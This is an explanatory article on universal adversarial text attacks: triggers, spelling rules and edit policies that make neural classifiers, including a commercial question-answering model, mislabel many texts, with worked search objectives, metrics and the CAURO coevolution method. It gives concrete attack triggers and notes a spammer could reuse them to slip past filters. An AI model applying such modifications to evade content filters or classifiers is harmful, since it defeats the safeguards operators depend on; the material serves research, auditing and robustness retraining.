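# Searching for universal adversarial text modifications that fool neural classifiers

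## What is a universal adversarial text modification?

A universal adversarial text modification is a single phrase, rewriting rule or editing policy that makes a neural classifier mislabel many different texts, including texts not used to find it. Once a search has found the modification, anyone can apply it to new texts without searching again. Two groups set out the idea for text in 2019. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) published short word sequences that flip the output of sentiment classifiers in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, and Li, Vargas and Sakurai (2019) published spelling rules with a similar effect in *Universal Rules for Fooling Deep Neural Networks based Text Classification*. Both groups tested on film reviews, which are convenient because they are short and have only two classes, positive and negative.

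### From text to class probabilities

A text classifier takes a text and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. It first splits the text into tokens, which may be characters, pieces of words or whole words, depending on the model. Each token corresponds to a one-hot vector, which has a 1 at the token's position in the vocabulary and 0s everywhere else. An embedding table maps this vector to a much shorter vector of real numbers. Training tends to give similar embeddings to words that occur in similar contexts.

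The rest of the network combines these vectors. Li and colleagues attacked convolutional networks built on 10,662 sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. In these networks, filters slide over a few neighbouring word vectors at a time, a pooling step keeps each filter's strongest response, and a last layer computes one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. For example, scores of 2 for positive and 0 for negative give probabilities of 88% and 12%.

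Training also needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, which is 0.13 at a probability of 88% and 4.6 at 1%. The gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss rises as each number in the network increases slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the network's weights so that the loss falls. If the weights are held fixed, the same calculation can be used to find which change to the input would raise the loss.

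### One search per text, or one search for all

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the correct label hasn't changed. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2019) define this formally. The classifier *f* labels the original *x* correctly, *f(x) = y*, and mislabels the altered version, *f(x′) ≠ y*, while an ideal classifier would still answer *y*. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong class, which is the same as aiming for any wrong class when there are only two classes. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) give the example of a sentiment classifier that rated "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive and "Spotless performance by the actor" 100% negative.

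Finding such a swap requires a search. If a text has *N* words and each has *M* possible substitutes, there are (*M* + 1)^*N* − 1 altered versions, as *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) points out. A twenty-word review with ten substitutes per word has about 670 billion billion. That is too many to try, so researchers use shortcuts. Singh (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, runs a genetic algorithm that proposes replacement words with similar embeddings. The method in *JevOut* (2026) uses up to 64 evaluations per decision, and on one set of legal texts it flipped 32 of the 80 decisions that the model had first got right. Both methods alter one text at a time, so each new text needs a new search.

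A universal search scores each candidate modification on a whole collection of texts, called the search set. Researchers then test the modifications it finds on a held-out set of texts that the search did not use. The usual measure is the flip rate, which is the share of correctly classified texts that the classifier mislabels after modification.

Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026), in *FlipJev*, ran both kinds of search against Jev, a commercial model that takes a question and a text and returns a probability for each possible answer. They used nine datasets, including news items, patents and court decisions. They first ran a separate search for each of 180 texts, with up to 2,000 queries per text, and flipped Jev's answer on 58 (32%). They then searched for one suffix per dataset, a short phrase added to the end of a text, and scored the candidates on ten texts. With no further search, the suffixes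 flipped the answer on 114 of 264 held-out texts (43%), while a neutral note in the same place flipped none.

The reused phrase did better overall, although the per-text search could in principle have found the same phrase, probably partly because the search budgets differed. The universal search could try 5,000 candidates on ten texts each, or 50,000 queries, while the per-text search had 2,000 queries per text and its success rate was still rising when they ran out. The results also varied by dataset. Per-text search did better on five of the nine, but the universal suffix was far ahead on the other four, with 63% success against 5% on encyclopedia entries. The comparison therefore doesn't show that universal modifications are stronger in general. Their advantage is efficiency. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey of the image literature, calls them much more efficient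 to compute. With the budgets of Liu and colleagues, one full-length universal search uses as many queries as 25 full-length per-text searches, and the resulting phrase can be applied to more texts without further queries.

The precedent comes from image recognition. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed one faint pattern of pixel changes for each of six networks. Adding a network's pattern to unseen images changed the predicted label of 78% to 94% of them. The pattern for VGG-19 also changed the labels of more than half the images on each of the other five networks.

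### Trigger, rule and policy

A universal text modification can take three forms. The table shows each one applied to two invented positive reviews. These edits are only illustrations and might well not fool a given classifier.

| Form | First review | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | This film is a warm and funny surprise. | A great cast and a sharp script. |
| Trigger | zoning tapping fiennes This film is a warm and funny surprise. | zoning tapping fiennes A great cast and a sharp script. |
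| Rule | This filam is a warm and fnuny surprise. | A great cast and a sharp script. |
| Policy | This movie is a warm and amusing surprise. | A great cast and a clever script. |

A trigger is a fixed string of words or tokens added to the beginning or end of every text. Because it doesn't depend on the text, anyone can use it by copying and pasting. The trigger in the table is a real example that Wallace and colleagues found using gradients.

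A rule is a find-and-change instruction. The rule in the table has two steps, each called a procedure. The first inserts an *a* after any *i* followed by *l*, which turns "film" into "filam", and the second swaps the letters wherever *u* is followed by *n*. The first procedure comes from Li and colleagues, whose coevolved rules were the first of their kind. Their rules contain up to thirty procedures but make at most five edits to any one text. The second review contains neither pair of letters, so the rule doesn't change it. Coverage, the share of texts that a rule changes, is therefore an upper limit on what the rule can achieve, a limit that triggers don't have.

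A policy is a learned function that chooses the next edit based on the current text. The term comes from reinforcement learning. As Zhang and colleagues describe it for language tasks, an agent picks each action according to its policy, updates its internal state, and receives a reward at the end of the sequence. For text modification, the state is the current text, the action is an edit, and the reward might be the fall in the probability of the correct class. In the first review, the policy replaces "funny" with "amusing", takes the changed sentence as its new input, replaces "film" with "movie" and stops. In the second, it makes one edit, to a different word. The search fixes only the function, so the edits vary from text to text. A policy is therefore universal in a weaker sense than a trigger, and it takes more work to use because someone has to run it on every text.

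### Why text is harder to search than images

The numbers that make up an image can each be changed slightly without visible effect, and the gradient gives the direction of the change. For text, *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that it is unclear how to measure the distance between two sentences, and that one cannot take a gradient with respect to a discrete input. No token lies halfway between "film" and "movie", for example. One can take a gradient with respect to the embeddings, which are continuous, but a slightly changed embedding usually matches no word in the vocabulary. A search must therefore either move from token to token or work in the embedding space and round to the nearest real word, and rounding can undo the change's effect on the classifier.

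The second difficulty is that changing a text can change its meaning. Deleting one "not" can reverse a review, whereas changing individual pixels does not turn a cat into another animal. Readers also notice altered words, and a spelling checker may correct them before the classifier receives the text. A universal modification has to be label-preserving, which means that the correct class, as a human reader would judge it, must stay the same for every text that is modified. Liu and colleagues ran into this problem with film reviews. Their search found the suffix "actually 'no'. the NO review", which changed the classifier's label on 13 of 30 held-out reviews, but a reader might reasonably take those words as part of the reviewer's verdict, in which case the classifier made no mistake. They therefore left the reviews out of their totals and kept to classification by topic and similar categories,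 where they could ban every word that names the subject. Adding a line about categories and answers to the end of a match report, for example, does not change its topic.

Texts also vary in length, whereas a pixel pattern can have the same dimensions as every image it is applied to. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes one solution, which is to add the same small vector to the embedding of every token, however many there are. The resulting embeddings need not correspond to anything a person could type. Triggers avoid the problem because they have a length of their own, independent of the text's, and rules and policies avoid it because they work on whatever words the text contains.

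### The four choices behind every search

Morris and colleagues found that they could rebuild 16 published attacks from four kinds of component: a transformation, a goal function, a set of constraints and a search method. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) adopts the same scheme and treats every attack as a constrained search problem. The components are mostly used to attack single texts, but designing a universal search requires the same four choices.

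1. What may vary? The answer could be three words at the front of the text, the letters in a chain of spelling procedures, or the parameters of a policy. It settles which modifications the search could ever find.
2. What does the search maximise? An attack on one text can stop as soon as the label flips. A universal search has to rank candidates that each flip some texts and miss others, so it needs a fitness, a single number computed over the search set, such as the average loss.
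3. What is forbidden? Limits on length, on the number of edits and on particular words keep the text readable and its correct label in place. Without them the easiest way to make a classifier call a bad review good is to add the word "amazing", which is why Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their triggers.
4. How does the search generate its next candidates? It might mutate and recombine the best ones so far, follow gradients, or train a policy by reward.

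Wallace and colleagues and Liu and colleagues, writing seven years apart, both vary a short string, average over a batch of texts and ban words that could change the correct label. But Wallace and colleagues use gradients to pick replacement tokens, while Liu and colleagues make random word edits and keep the best.

### Access to the model, and who wants the result

That difference follows from access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights and gradients. Black-box access means having only its outputs, and methods differ in which outputs they need. Singh's algorithm needs the raw scores, Liu and colleagues used the probabilities, and the rule search of Li and colleagues needs only whether the predicted class changed. Li and colleagues write that they need no information about the target model in advance, which is fair, but their search still has to run the model repeatedly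 to see which rules work.

Access to the target model matters much less once the search is over. Wallace and colleagues stress that using a trigger requires no prior access to the model, and that triggers can be shared with people who could not have found one themselves. An attacker without white-box access can also run the search on their own model, trained on similar data, and hope that the trigger transfers, meaning that it works on a model other than the one used in the search. For a spammer trying to get past a filter, reusing a trigger is much easier than running a new search for every message.

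Auditors want universal modifications because one that works on thousands of texts points to a general pattern in the model's behavior, whereas an adversarial example built for one review may depend on some accident of that review's wording. Wallace and colleagues found such a modification for models of natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When they put "nobody" in front of the second sentence, one model labeled as contradictions 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence had originally followed from the first. It is debatable whether the correct label always stays the same after that change, but a model that gives the same answer almost regardless of the two sentences is relying far more on the added word than on the relation between them. Wallace and colleagues traced the pattern to known biases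 in the training data. Auditors can also use the modifications they find to retrain a model. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) retrained a film-review classifier on the triggers they had found and raised its accuracy from 0.12 to 0.48.

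## What should the search maximise, and over which texts?

A universal search looks for one modification that works well on average, so its result depends on how it scores each text and on which texts go into the average. Wallace and colleagues write the goal as an expected loss. The best trigger is the one with the lowest average loss for a chosen target class over all texts of some kind, such as all positive film reviews. Nobody can average over every review that anyone might write, so in practice the search averages over the *N* texts in its search set. Let *m*(*x*) be the text *x* after a modification *m*, *f* the classifier, *c* the target class and *L* the loss. The search then tries to find the *m* that minimises

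(1/*N*) × [ *L*(*c*, *f*(*m*(*x*₁))) + *L*(*c*, *f*(*m*(*x*₂))) + … + *L*(*c*, *f*(*m*(*x*ₙ))) ].

For a trigger, *m*(*x*) is the trigger followed by the text. For a rule or a policy, it is the edited text, and the rest of the formula stays the same. Since *c* is a wrong class, a low loss means the classifier is confident in a wrong answer.

An untargeted search instead maximises the average loss for the correct class, whichever wrong class the classifier then picks. In natural language inference, which has three classes, Wallace and colleagues tried "sad" and "nobody" as triggers on pairs whose second sentence follows from the first. The model got 0.50% of them right with "sad" and 0.15% with "nobody", so the two words are about equally good as untargeted triggers. But with "sad" the model labelled 94.19% of the pairs neutral, whereas with "nobody" it labelled almost all of them contradictions.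 A targeted search for contradictions would therefore keep "nobody" and reject "sad".

### Which texts belong in the search set

No modification can flip a text that the classifier already gets wrong. Such a text usually has a low loss for the target class whatever the candidate modification, so leaving it in the search set makes every candidate look better than it is. Arockiaraj and colleagues started from a classifier that got 91% of the positive reviews in their test subset right. Had they counted every "negative" answer as a success, an empty trigger would have scored 9%. They reported accuracy with and without the trigger, so readers can see how many errors the classifier made before the attack. Liu and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier got right with high confidence. This excludes borderline texts, which almost any extra words might flip, but it probably also makes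 the flip rate lower than it would be on all correctly classified texts.

The search set should usually contain a single class. A trigger that makes a sentiment classifier label every text "negative" flips every positive review, but on an evenly mixed set it can flip only half the texts, because the other half are already negative. Under an untargeted loss, the trigger also raises the loss on the positive reviews and lowers it on the negative ones, so the two effects partly cancel. Wallace and colleagues therefore ran a separate search for each direction. They found "zoning tapping fiennes" for changing predictions from positive to negative and "comedy comedy blutarsky" for the reverse.

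Spelling rules are a partial exception, because a misspelling can hide the words a classifier relies on in reviews of either class. A mixed search set therefore makes more sense for a rule than for a trigger.

### Flip rate, mean probability and cross-entropy

Besides the flip rate, searches commonly use two other measures. The mean target-class probability is the average probability the classifier gives to the wrong class that the search is meant to produce. Cross-entropy, the loss from the formula above, is the average negative logarithm of that same probability. The measures can disagree even on four texts. The invented example below has two classes, so a text flips when its target probability passes 0.5.

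| Candidate | Target probability on each text | Flip rate | Mean probability | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.45 | 0% | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.90, 0.60, 0.05, 0.05 | 50% | 0.40 | 1.65 |

B flips two texts and A flips none, but A does better on the other two measures. B would be the better result if the search had to stop here, but A is probably the better place to continue from. Raising the target class's score by slightly more than 0.2 relative to the other class would flip all four of A's texts, while B's remaining two texts need a rise of about 2.9.

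Flip rate is what the researcher ultimately wants to maximise, and it is the only one of the three that a search can use when the model returns only a label. The accuracy and utility scores of coevolved spelling rules, for example, need only labels. But flip rate often doesn't change when a candidate gets closer to flipping a text. Candidate A would score zero whether its probabilities were 0.45 or 0.01, so a search on flip rate cannot distinguish a near miss from a hopeless phrase. This matters most at the start of a search. Liu and colleagues' starting phrase for their universal searches flipped no text on any of the nine datasets, and most small edits to it would presumably have scored zero too.

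Mean probability rises when a text moves closer to the threshold without crossing it, so it suits a black-box search with access to probabilities, and Liu and colleagues use it. But it also rises when a text moves from 0.6 to 0.9, which changes no label. A mean above one half is also a poor guide to the number of flips. If one text out of ten is at 1.0 and the other nine are at 0.45, the mean is 0.505 but only one label flips. If nine are at 0.51 and one is at 0, the mean is 0.459 but nine labels flip.

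Cross-entropy puts most of the weight on the texts that are furthest from flipping. Raising a text's target probability from 0.05 to 0.10 lowers its loss by 0.69, as does raising it from 0.45 to 0.90. In the table, B's two hardest texts account for 91% of its total loss. With two classes, a small rise *d* in the target class's score increases the target probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)*d* and reduces the cross-entropy by about (1 − *p*)*d*. The first quantity is largest at *p* = 0.5, so a search on mean probability gains most from borderline texts, while the second is largest near *p* = 0, so a search on cross-entropy gains most from the texts furthest from flipping. Cross-entropy is therefore useful for finding a modification that works on many texts, but it can waste effort if a few texts in the search set will never flip.

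Untargeted search maximises the loss for the correct class, while targeted search minimises the loss for the target class. With two classes, these objectives are equivalent on a single text, but their averages over several texts can rank candidates differently. The average loss for the correct class is 0.60 for A and 0.83 for B, so a search that maximises it selects B. Because this loss has no upper limit, a search can keep raising the average without flipping any more texts. For example, pushing an already flipped text from a target probability of 0.90 to 0.99 adds another 2.3 to its loss. Minimising the loss for the target class is therefore safer for a universal search, even with only two classes. A sensible compromise is to guide the search by mean probability or cross-entropy and then choose among the finalists by flip rate.

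### Small batches and noisy scores

Testing a candidate takes one query for each text in the search set. With the same number of queries, Liu and colleagues could have tested only 500 candidates on a hundred texts, instead of 5,000 on ten. But a smaller batch gives a noisier score. A phrase that flips 43% of all texts of some kind will quite often flip three of a particular ten, or six. The standard deviation of the measured flip rate is about 16 percentage points with ten texts and 5 with a hundred.

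Scoring all candidates on the same ten texts removes part of this noise, because an unusually easy batch is easy for all of them. However, it also lets the search overfit to those ten texts. Wallace and colleagues instead average the gradient over the current batch, score the resulting candidates on that batch, and move on to another for the next update, so a trigger that happened to suit one batch has to do well on the next. A candidate that scored 0.50 on an easy batch may be worse than one that scored 0.45 on a hard batch, so a search that carries its best candidates forward should score them again on the new texts before comparing them with new candidates.

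Some models give different scores when the same query is repeated. Liu and colleagues found that Jev's probabilities for attacked emails had a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04 across identical queries. A search that always keeps the top-scoring candidate will tend to pick candidates whose scores were raised by this noise. Liu and colleagues generate 64 candidates per round. If all 64 were equally good and the search queried each once on a single text, the highest score would be about 0.08 too high on average. Averaging each candidate's score over ten texts would cut that error to roughly a third.

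To fix this, they query each new best suffix three more times and accept it only if at least two of those queries also flip the answer. This catches most false alarms but not all. A suffix that flips the answer one time in five still passes such a test about 10% of the time, and a long search tests many suffixes. In the per-text searches, 50 of the 58 targets with a confirmed flip also flipped on at least six of ten fresh queries. The other eight, about one in seven, flipped on fewer than six.

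### Adding a second goal

A search that maximises fitness alone tends to produce long, strange or meaning-changing modifications. Researchers therefore add other goals, such as brevity, fluency or similarity to the original text, and they need some way to trade these off against the flip rate. Take four invented candidates:

| Candidate | Flip rate | Similarity to the original |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80% | 0.20 |
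| Q | 45% | 0.45 |
| R | 20% | 0.80 |
| S | 40% | 0.40 |

The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each goal by a weight that puts it on a common scale, then adds the results. Arockiaraj and colleagues combined the classifier's loss, which ran from 0 to 5, with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a phrase, which ran from 0 to 100,000. They multiplied perplexity by −0.00005, so the least natural phrases lose 5 points. Halving the perplexity from 2,000 to 1,000 raises the score by only 0.05, so the term mainly penalises gibberish. It also doesn't stop a trigger from changing the text's correct label. One of the resulting triggers, "irredeemably disgusting garbage", is good English but expresses a strongly negative opinion.

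A search by weighted sum can also miss balanced compromises, such as Q in the table. No choice of weights ranks Q first. If the weights add up to one, Q always scores 0.45, while at least one of P and R scores 0.50 or more.

A hard limit that discards every candidate with a similarity below 0.40 would lead the search to Q rather than S or R, because Q has the highest flip rate among the rest. Liu and colleagues set a hard limit of 32 tokens, and Arockiaraj and colleagues allowed only triggers that match certain word-class patterns, such as adverb-adjective-noun. A hard limit guarantees that the chosen candidate meets it, but a candidate gets no credit for doing better than the limit, and the search may have to pass through forbidden candidates to reach good permitted ones.

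Lexicographic ranking compares candidates on the most important goal first and uses the others only to break ties. With flip rate first, P wins despite its poor similarity. The first goal should be coarse, because ties almost never happen on a finely graded number and the later goals would then hardly matter. Liu and colleagues, for instance, first check only whether the mean target probability exceeds one half, and then consider length.

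The fourth method keeps several winners. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Q dominates S, but none of P, Q and R dominates another, so these three form the Pareto front. Finding them requires no weights, but someone must still choose one at the end.

Mathai, Khare and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization*, used this method to attack film-review classifiers, with a separate search for each text. They start from a population of 64 rewrites of a review, made by replacing important words with near-synonyms and, in one version, adding typing errors. Each rewrite gets three scores:

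1. The first is the absolute change in the classifier's probability.
2. The second is word overlap by position. Two four-word sentences that agree in two positions share 2 of 6 words and score 1/3.
3. The third is similarity of meaning, which they compute from vectors that a sentence-encoding network produces.

The NSGA-II algorithm then sorts parents and offspring into successive fronts and fills the next generation from the best fronts down. When it has to choose within a front, it selects candidates in sparsely occupied regions to keep the population varied. After at most 60 generations, Mathai and colleagues select one rewrite by multiplying the two similarity scores and dividing by a perplexity score raised to the power 1.2. That exponent is an arbitrary weighting of the kind that a Pareto front avoids during the search. The first score is also flawed because it takes the absolute change,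 so raising confidence in the correct class from 60% to 99% counts as much as lowering it to 21%.

When its edits included typing errors, the method fooled the classifiers on 65.67% of short reviews and 36.45% of long ones, averaged over three models. DeepWordBug, an earlier attack that relies on typing errors, fooled them on 43.93% and 18.1%. Without typing errors, the method's averages fell to about 50% and 27%, which narrowed its advantage. It changed around two words per short review, while DeepWordBug changed nearly six. In a study with 34 students and researchers, 94% gave the original and the rewrite the same label and 85% judged their meanings similar. These are good results, but they don't show how much the Pareto selection contributed, because DeepWordBug also edits the text differently and Mathai and colleagues don't report running their own search with a single combined score.

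A universal search could average each of the same three scores over the search set. Averaging similarity is risky, however, because a rule that preserves the meaning of 95 reviews but reverses it in five would still have a high average. Also requiring a minimum similarity for every text would help.

Adding a second goal to a search can make it less effective, by an amount that depends on what the original search was exploiting. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes a universal trigger search against a fact-checking model, which decides whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. Adding a similarity goal made the modified claims closer in meaning to the originals in five of six directions. In the direction from "supports" to "refutes", it also reduced the damage to the model's performance by 0.642 compared with the original search. Much of that reduction may not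 be a real loss of effectiveness, because the original triggers often reversed the meaning of the claim, which made "refutes" the right answer.

### Searching without a dataset

A trigger search needs texts to run on, but an attacker may have a model without its training data. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, use the model to generate the texts. They begin with a row of repeated words, "the the the", and replace the words one position at a time, using gradients to choose replacements that make the classifier more confident in a given class. They call the result a class impression. One impression of a positive review begins "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall". They vary the length and the starting words, and sometimes pick a replacement at random from the best few, to get a varied set for each class. They then run an ordinary trigger search on these impressions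 as if they were real texts.

The method replaces 900 real film reviews with 300 impressions, and 9,000 real inference pairs with 400. It still needs access to the model. Singla and colleagues motivate their work with Google's commercial sentiment service, but their search needs gradients with respect to the word embeddings, and that service returns only scores.

The table gives accuracy on real texts of each class before and after adding the best reported trigger. The figures for inference are from ESIM, the model on which Singla and colleagues ran the search.

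| Task and correct class | No trigger | Trigger from impressions | Trigger from real texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive | 93.6% | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Film reviews: negative | 80.3% | 8.1% | 7.9% |
| Inference: follows | 91% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| Inference: neutral | 88% | 12% | 12% |
| Inference: contradiction | 79% | 66% | 64% |
| Sentence pairs: paraphrase | 95% | 45% | not reported |
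| Sentence pairs: not a paraphrase | 80.9% | 61.6% | not reported |

On reviews and inference, invented texts did almost exactly as well as real ones. For pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, both searches found the same word, "nobody". This is surprising because the impressions for inference are unreadable lists of words, and the two sentences in each pair have no apparent relation. Singla and colleagues also made impressions of the second sentence alone, and the resulting triggers still brought accuracy on the "follows" pairs below 1%. Apparently, a search set does not have to resemble real text, as long as it contains the words that the model associates with the class.

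Two of the results deserve less weight than the figures suggest. The trigger for positive reviews was "useless endurance useless", although Singla and colleagues say they removed sentiment words from the vocabulary. Some of the drop may have occurred because the trigger changed the correct label, as with the film-review suffix that Liu and colleagues set aside. The trigger for negative reviews, "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", is better evidence because two of its three words are surnames.

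The paraphrase results are also weaker than Singla and colleagues claim. They write that the triggers reduced accuracy by more than 70% for both classes, but in their own figures accuracy fell by 50 and 19 percentage points. They ran no search on real sentence pairs for comparison, so it is unclear whether the impressions were a poor substitute for data on this task or the paraphrase model was harder to fool.

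## How does coevolution build a rule from small character edits?

The spelling rules that Li and colleagues presented at the IEEE Congress on Evolutionary Computation in June 2019 change the words in a text, whereas a trigger search varies a phrase and leaves the text itself alone. Rules that replace whole words already existed, but a misspelling has the advantage of looking accidental, and readers can usually tell which word the writer meant.

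CAURO is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps a population of candidates, each a single character edit. In each of many rounds, called generations, it scores the candidates and replaces the worst with new ones. An edit is of little use alone, so its score comes from the rules that contain it.

### Three kinds of edit

A procedure looks for two particular letters next to each other and makes one small change there. Li and colleagues use three kinds:

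- A swap exchanges the two letters. With the pair *oc*, it turns "rock" into "rcok".
- A deletion removes the second letter. With the pair *oo*, it removes the second *o*, so "room" becomes "rom".
- An insertion adds a letter after the pair, like the *a* after *il* that turns "film" into "filam".

A procedure takes no account of what a word means. The insertion above also changes "brilliant", "until" and "silly".

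If a procedure can use any of the 26 letters in each position, the 676 ordered pairs allow 676 swaps (26 of them useless, because swapping a double letter changes nothing), 676 deletions and 17,576 insertions, or 18,928 procedures in all. Testing each one separately on ten thousand texts would take about 190 million queries and still wouldn't show which procedures work well together. An ordered list of five procedures can take about 2 × 10²¹ forms, and a list of thirty about 2 × 10¹²⁸.

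### From edits to a rule

A rule is an ordered list of procedures. Each procedure in turn makes its edit if its letter pair occurs in the text, and is skipped otherwise. The process stops after five edits or at the end of the list.

Without this limit, a rule of thirty procedures could misspell most of the words in a short review. Even five edits can misspell a quarter of the words in a twenty-word sentence. A reader would notice the errors but would probably still understand the review.

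The limit also makes the order of the procedures important. Suppose a rule of thirty procedures starts with the pairs *th*, *he*, *in*, *er* and *an*, which are among the most common in English. Many reviews would reach the five-edit limit on these pairs alone, and the other 25 procedures would hardly ever be used. If the list starts with rarer pairs, the later procedures can edit texts in which the earlier ones have no match.

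### Evolving the parts instead of the whole

Cooperative coevolution keeps a population of procedures, combines them into complete rules, and uses the rules' scores to decide which procedures to keep. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would keep a population of complete rules instead, so it might lose three excellent procedures by discarding a rule that also contains 27 useless ones.

Potter and De Jong proposed the approach in 1994, in *A Cooperative Coevolutionary Approach to Function Optimization*, and suggested that it could also produce neural networks and sets of rules. Their algorithm has a separate population for each part of the problem. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning via Cooperative Coevolution* (2024) explains that the algorithm scores a candidate for one part by putting it into a complete reference solution and evaluating the result. A candidate value for the third variable,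 for example, replaces the third variable of the reference solution. The best candidate for each variable then goes into the reference solution.

Separate populations make sense when each part has a fixed role. In a spelling rule, any procedure can go anywhere in the list, so CAURO needs only one population. *Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018) also mentions this arrangement. An older example is SANE, which Moriarty and Miikkulainen described in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning Through Symbiotic Evolution*. Each individual in SANE's population is a single neuron, and the algorithm combines these neurons into networks. On the task of balancing an inverted pendulum, SANE formed effective networks twice as fast as Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method.

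Evolving parts also makes better use of each query, because a single test of a 30-procedure rule provides some evidence about all 30 procedures. The evidence about any one of them is weak, however, because the result also depends on the other 29.

### Accuracy, utility and replacement

CAURO gives each procedure two scores. Accuracy concerns how reliably the classifier fails when the procedure has made an edit, and utility concerns how much the procedure achieves over the whole collection of texts. A simple way to write them for a procedure *p* is to count over all the rules that contain it:

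accuracy(*p*) = texts that *p* edits and the classifier then mislabels ÷ texts that *p* edits

utility(*p*) = texts that *p* edits and the classifier then mislabels ÷ texts on which *p* could have acted

The second denominator counts every text given to a rule that contains *p*, including texts without the letter pair. Written this way, utility equals accuracy multiplied by the procedure's own coverage.

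Neither accuracy nor utility would be enough alone. A procedure that edits one text in ten thousand has an accuracy of 100% if the classifier mislabels that text, but a rule made of thirty such procedures would leave almost every text unchanged. Utility removes these rare pairs and favours common ones, because a procedure can only succeed on texts that contain its pair.

After scoring, CAURO replaces the worst 20% of procedures on each measure with new random ones. These two groups may overlap, so each generation replaces between 20% and 40% of the population. If the population were 100, for example, a hundred generations would add 2,000 to 4,000 new procedures. Even with no repeats, that is at most about a fifth of the 18,928 possible procedures.

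Many evolutionary algorithms create new candidates by altering or recombining successful ones, but random replacement doesn't build on the survivors. For edits this small, that probably makes the search only modestly less effective, since knowing that a swap of *u* and *n* works well is little help in predicting whether a swap of *u* and *m* will.

### One generation by hand

In this invented example, the classifier adds one point for each of the words "fun", "funny", "good" and "brilliant", subtracts one for "dull" and ignores every other word. It labels a review positive if the total is above zero and negative otherwise. The population has four procedures: swap *un*, delete the second *o* of *oo*, insert *a* after *il*, and swap *th*.

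Two rules use these procedures. Rule 1 tries the *un* swap, the insertion and the *th* swap, in that order. Rule 2 tries the *un* swap, the deletion and the *th* swap. Each procedure makes at most one edit per review, so no review reaches the limit of five edits.

| Original review | After rule 1 | After rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| the film is fun | hte filam is fnu (flips) | hte film is fnu (flips) |
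| the script is brilliant | hte script is brilaliant (flips) | hte script is brilliant |
| the cast is good | hte cast is good | hte cast is god (flips) |
| the story is good and funny | hte story is good and fnuny | hte story is god and fnuny (flips) |
| a dull plot | a dull plot | a dull plot |

The classifier labels all five original reviews correctly. Rule 1 flips the label on two of them, and rule 2 flips it on three. The next table adds up the results for each procedure. Two procedures belong to both rules, so each of those was tried ten times.

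| Procedure | Chances | Edits | Edits followed by a flip | Accuracy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap *un* | 10 | 4 | 3 | 75% | 30% |
| Delete second *o* of *oo* | 5 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| Insert *a* after *il* | 5 | 2 | 2 | 100% | 40% |
| Swap *th* | 10 | 8 | 5 | 62.5% | 50% |

With only four procedures, the closest equivalent to removing 20% is removing the lowest-scoring one on each measure. The *th* swap has the lowest accuracy and the *un* swap has the lowest utility, so new random procedures replace both.

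Removing the *th* swap is right, because the classifier ignores "the" and misspelling it never changes the score. The swap has the highest utility of the four procedures only because four of the five reviews contain "the". The *un* swap should have been kept, because a rule combining it with the deletion and the insertion would flip four reviews, while the two surviving procedures can flip only two between them. The next generation therefore starts further from the best rule, unless one of the new procedures happens to be unusually effective.

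### Which procedure deserves the credit

The *th* swap scored well because it appeared in the same rules as procedures that worked. *Efficient Credit Assignment through Evaluation Function Decomposition*, a paper in NASA's technical archive, describes the general problem. When all the genes of a solution share one evaluation, each gene gets credit for what the others contribute.

The opposite error also occurs. The review "the story is good and funny" contains two positive words, so a rule must misspell both to fool the classifier. The *un* swap made the same edit in both rules, but it failed in rule 1 and succeeded in rule 2 because only rule 2 also misspelled "good".

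One remedy is to test each part with several sets of partners, though this requires more evaluations. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) uses this approach with teams of simulated agents, because a bad agent may land in a good team once but is unlikely to do so repeatedly. *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (2023), which applies coevolution to safety testing, treats the choice of partners as one of the main decisions in designing a coevolutionary algorithm.

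For spelling rules, testing each procedure with several sets of partners would improve accuracy as a measure, but not utility. Over many rules, the accuracy of the *th* swap would settle near the rate at which the other procedures flip reviews containing *th*. A useful procedure would settle above the rate at which the others flip the texts it edits, so accuracy would tend to separate useful edits from harmless ones. The *th* swap would still score high on utility because the pair is so common.

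A more direct method is to rerun each rule without the procedure and count how many flips disappear. In the example, removing the *un* swap eliminates three flips across the two rules, removing the deletion eliminates two, removing the insertion eliminates one, and removing the *th* swap eliminates none. This ranks the *un* swap first, whereas utility ranked it last. But checking every procedure in a thirty-procedure rule takes thirty extra passes over the texts, which would require a lot of computation for a dataset of ten thousand.

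### What the rules achieved

Li and colleagues evolved rules of 5, 10 and 30 procedures to fool two convolutional networks that classify film reviews. After 100 generations, the evolved rules fooled the first network on 38.67% of texts, compared with 9.29% for random search. They fooled the second network on over 20% of texts.

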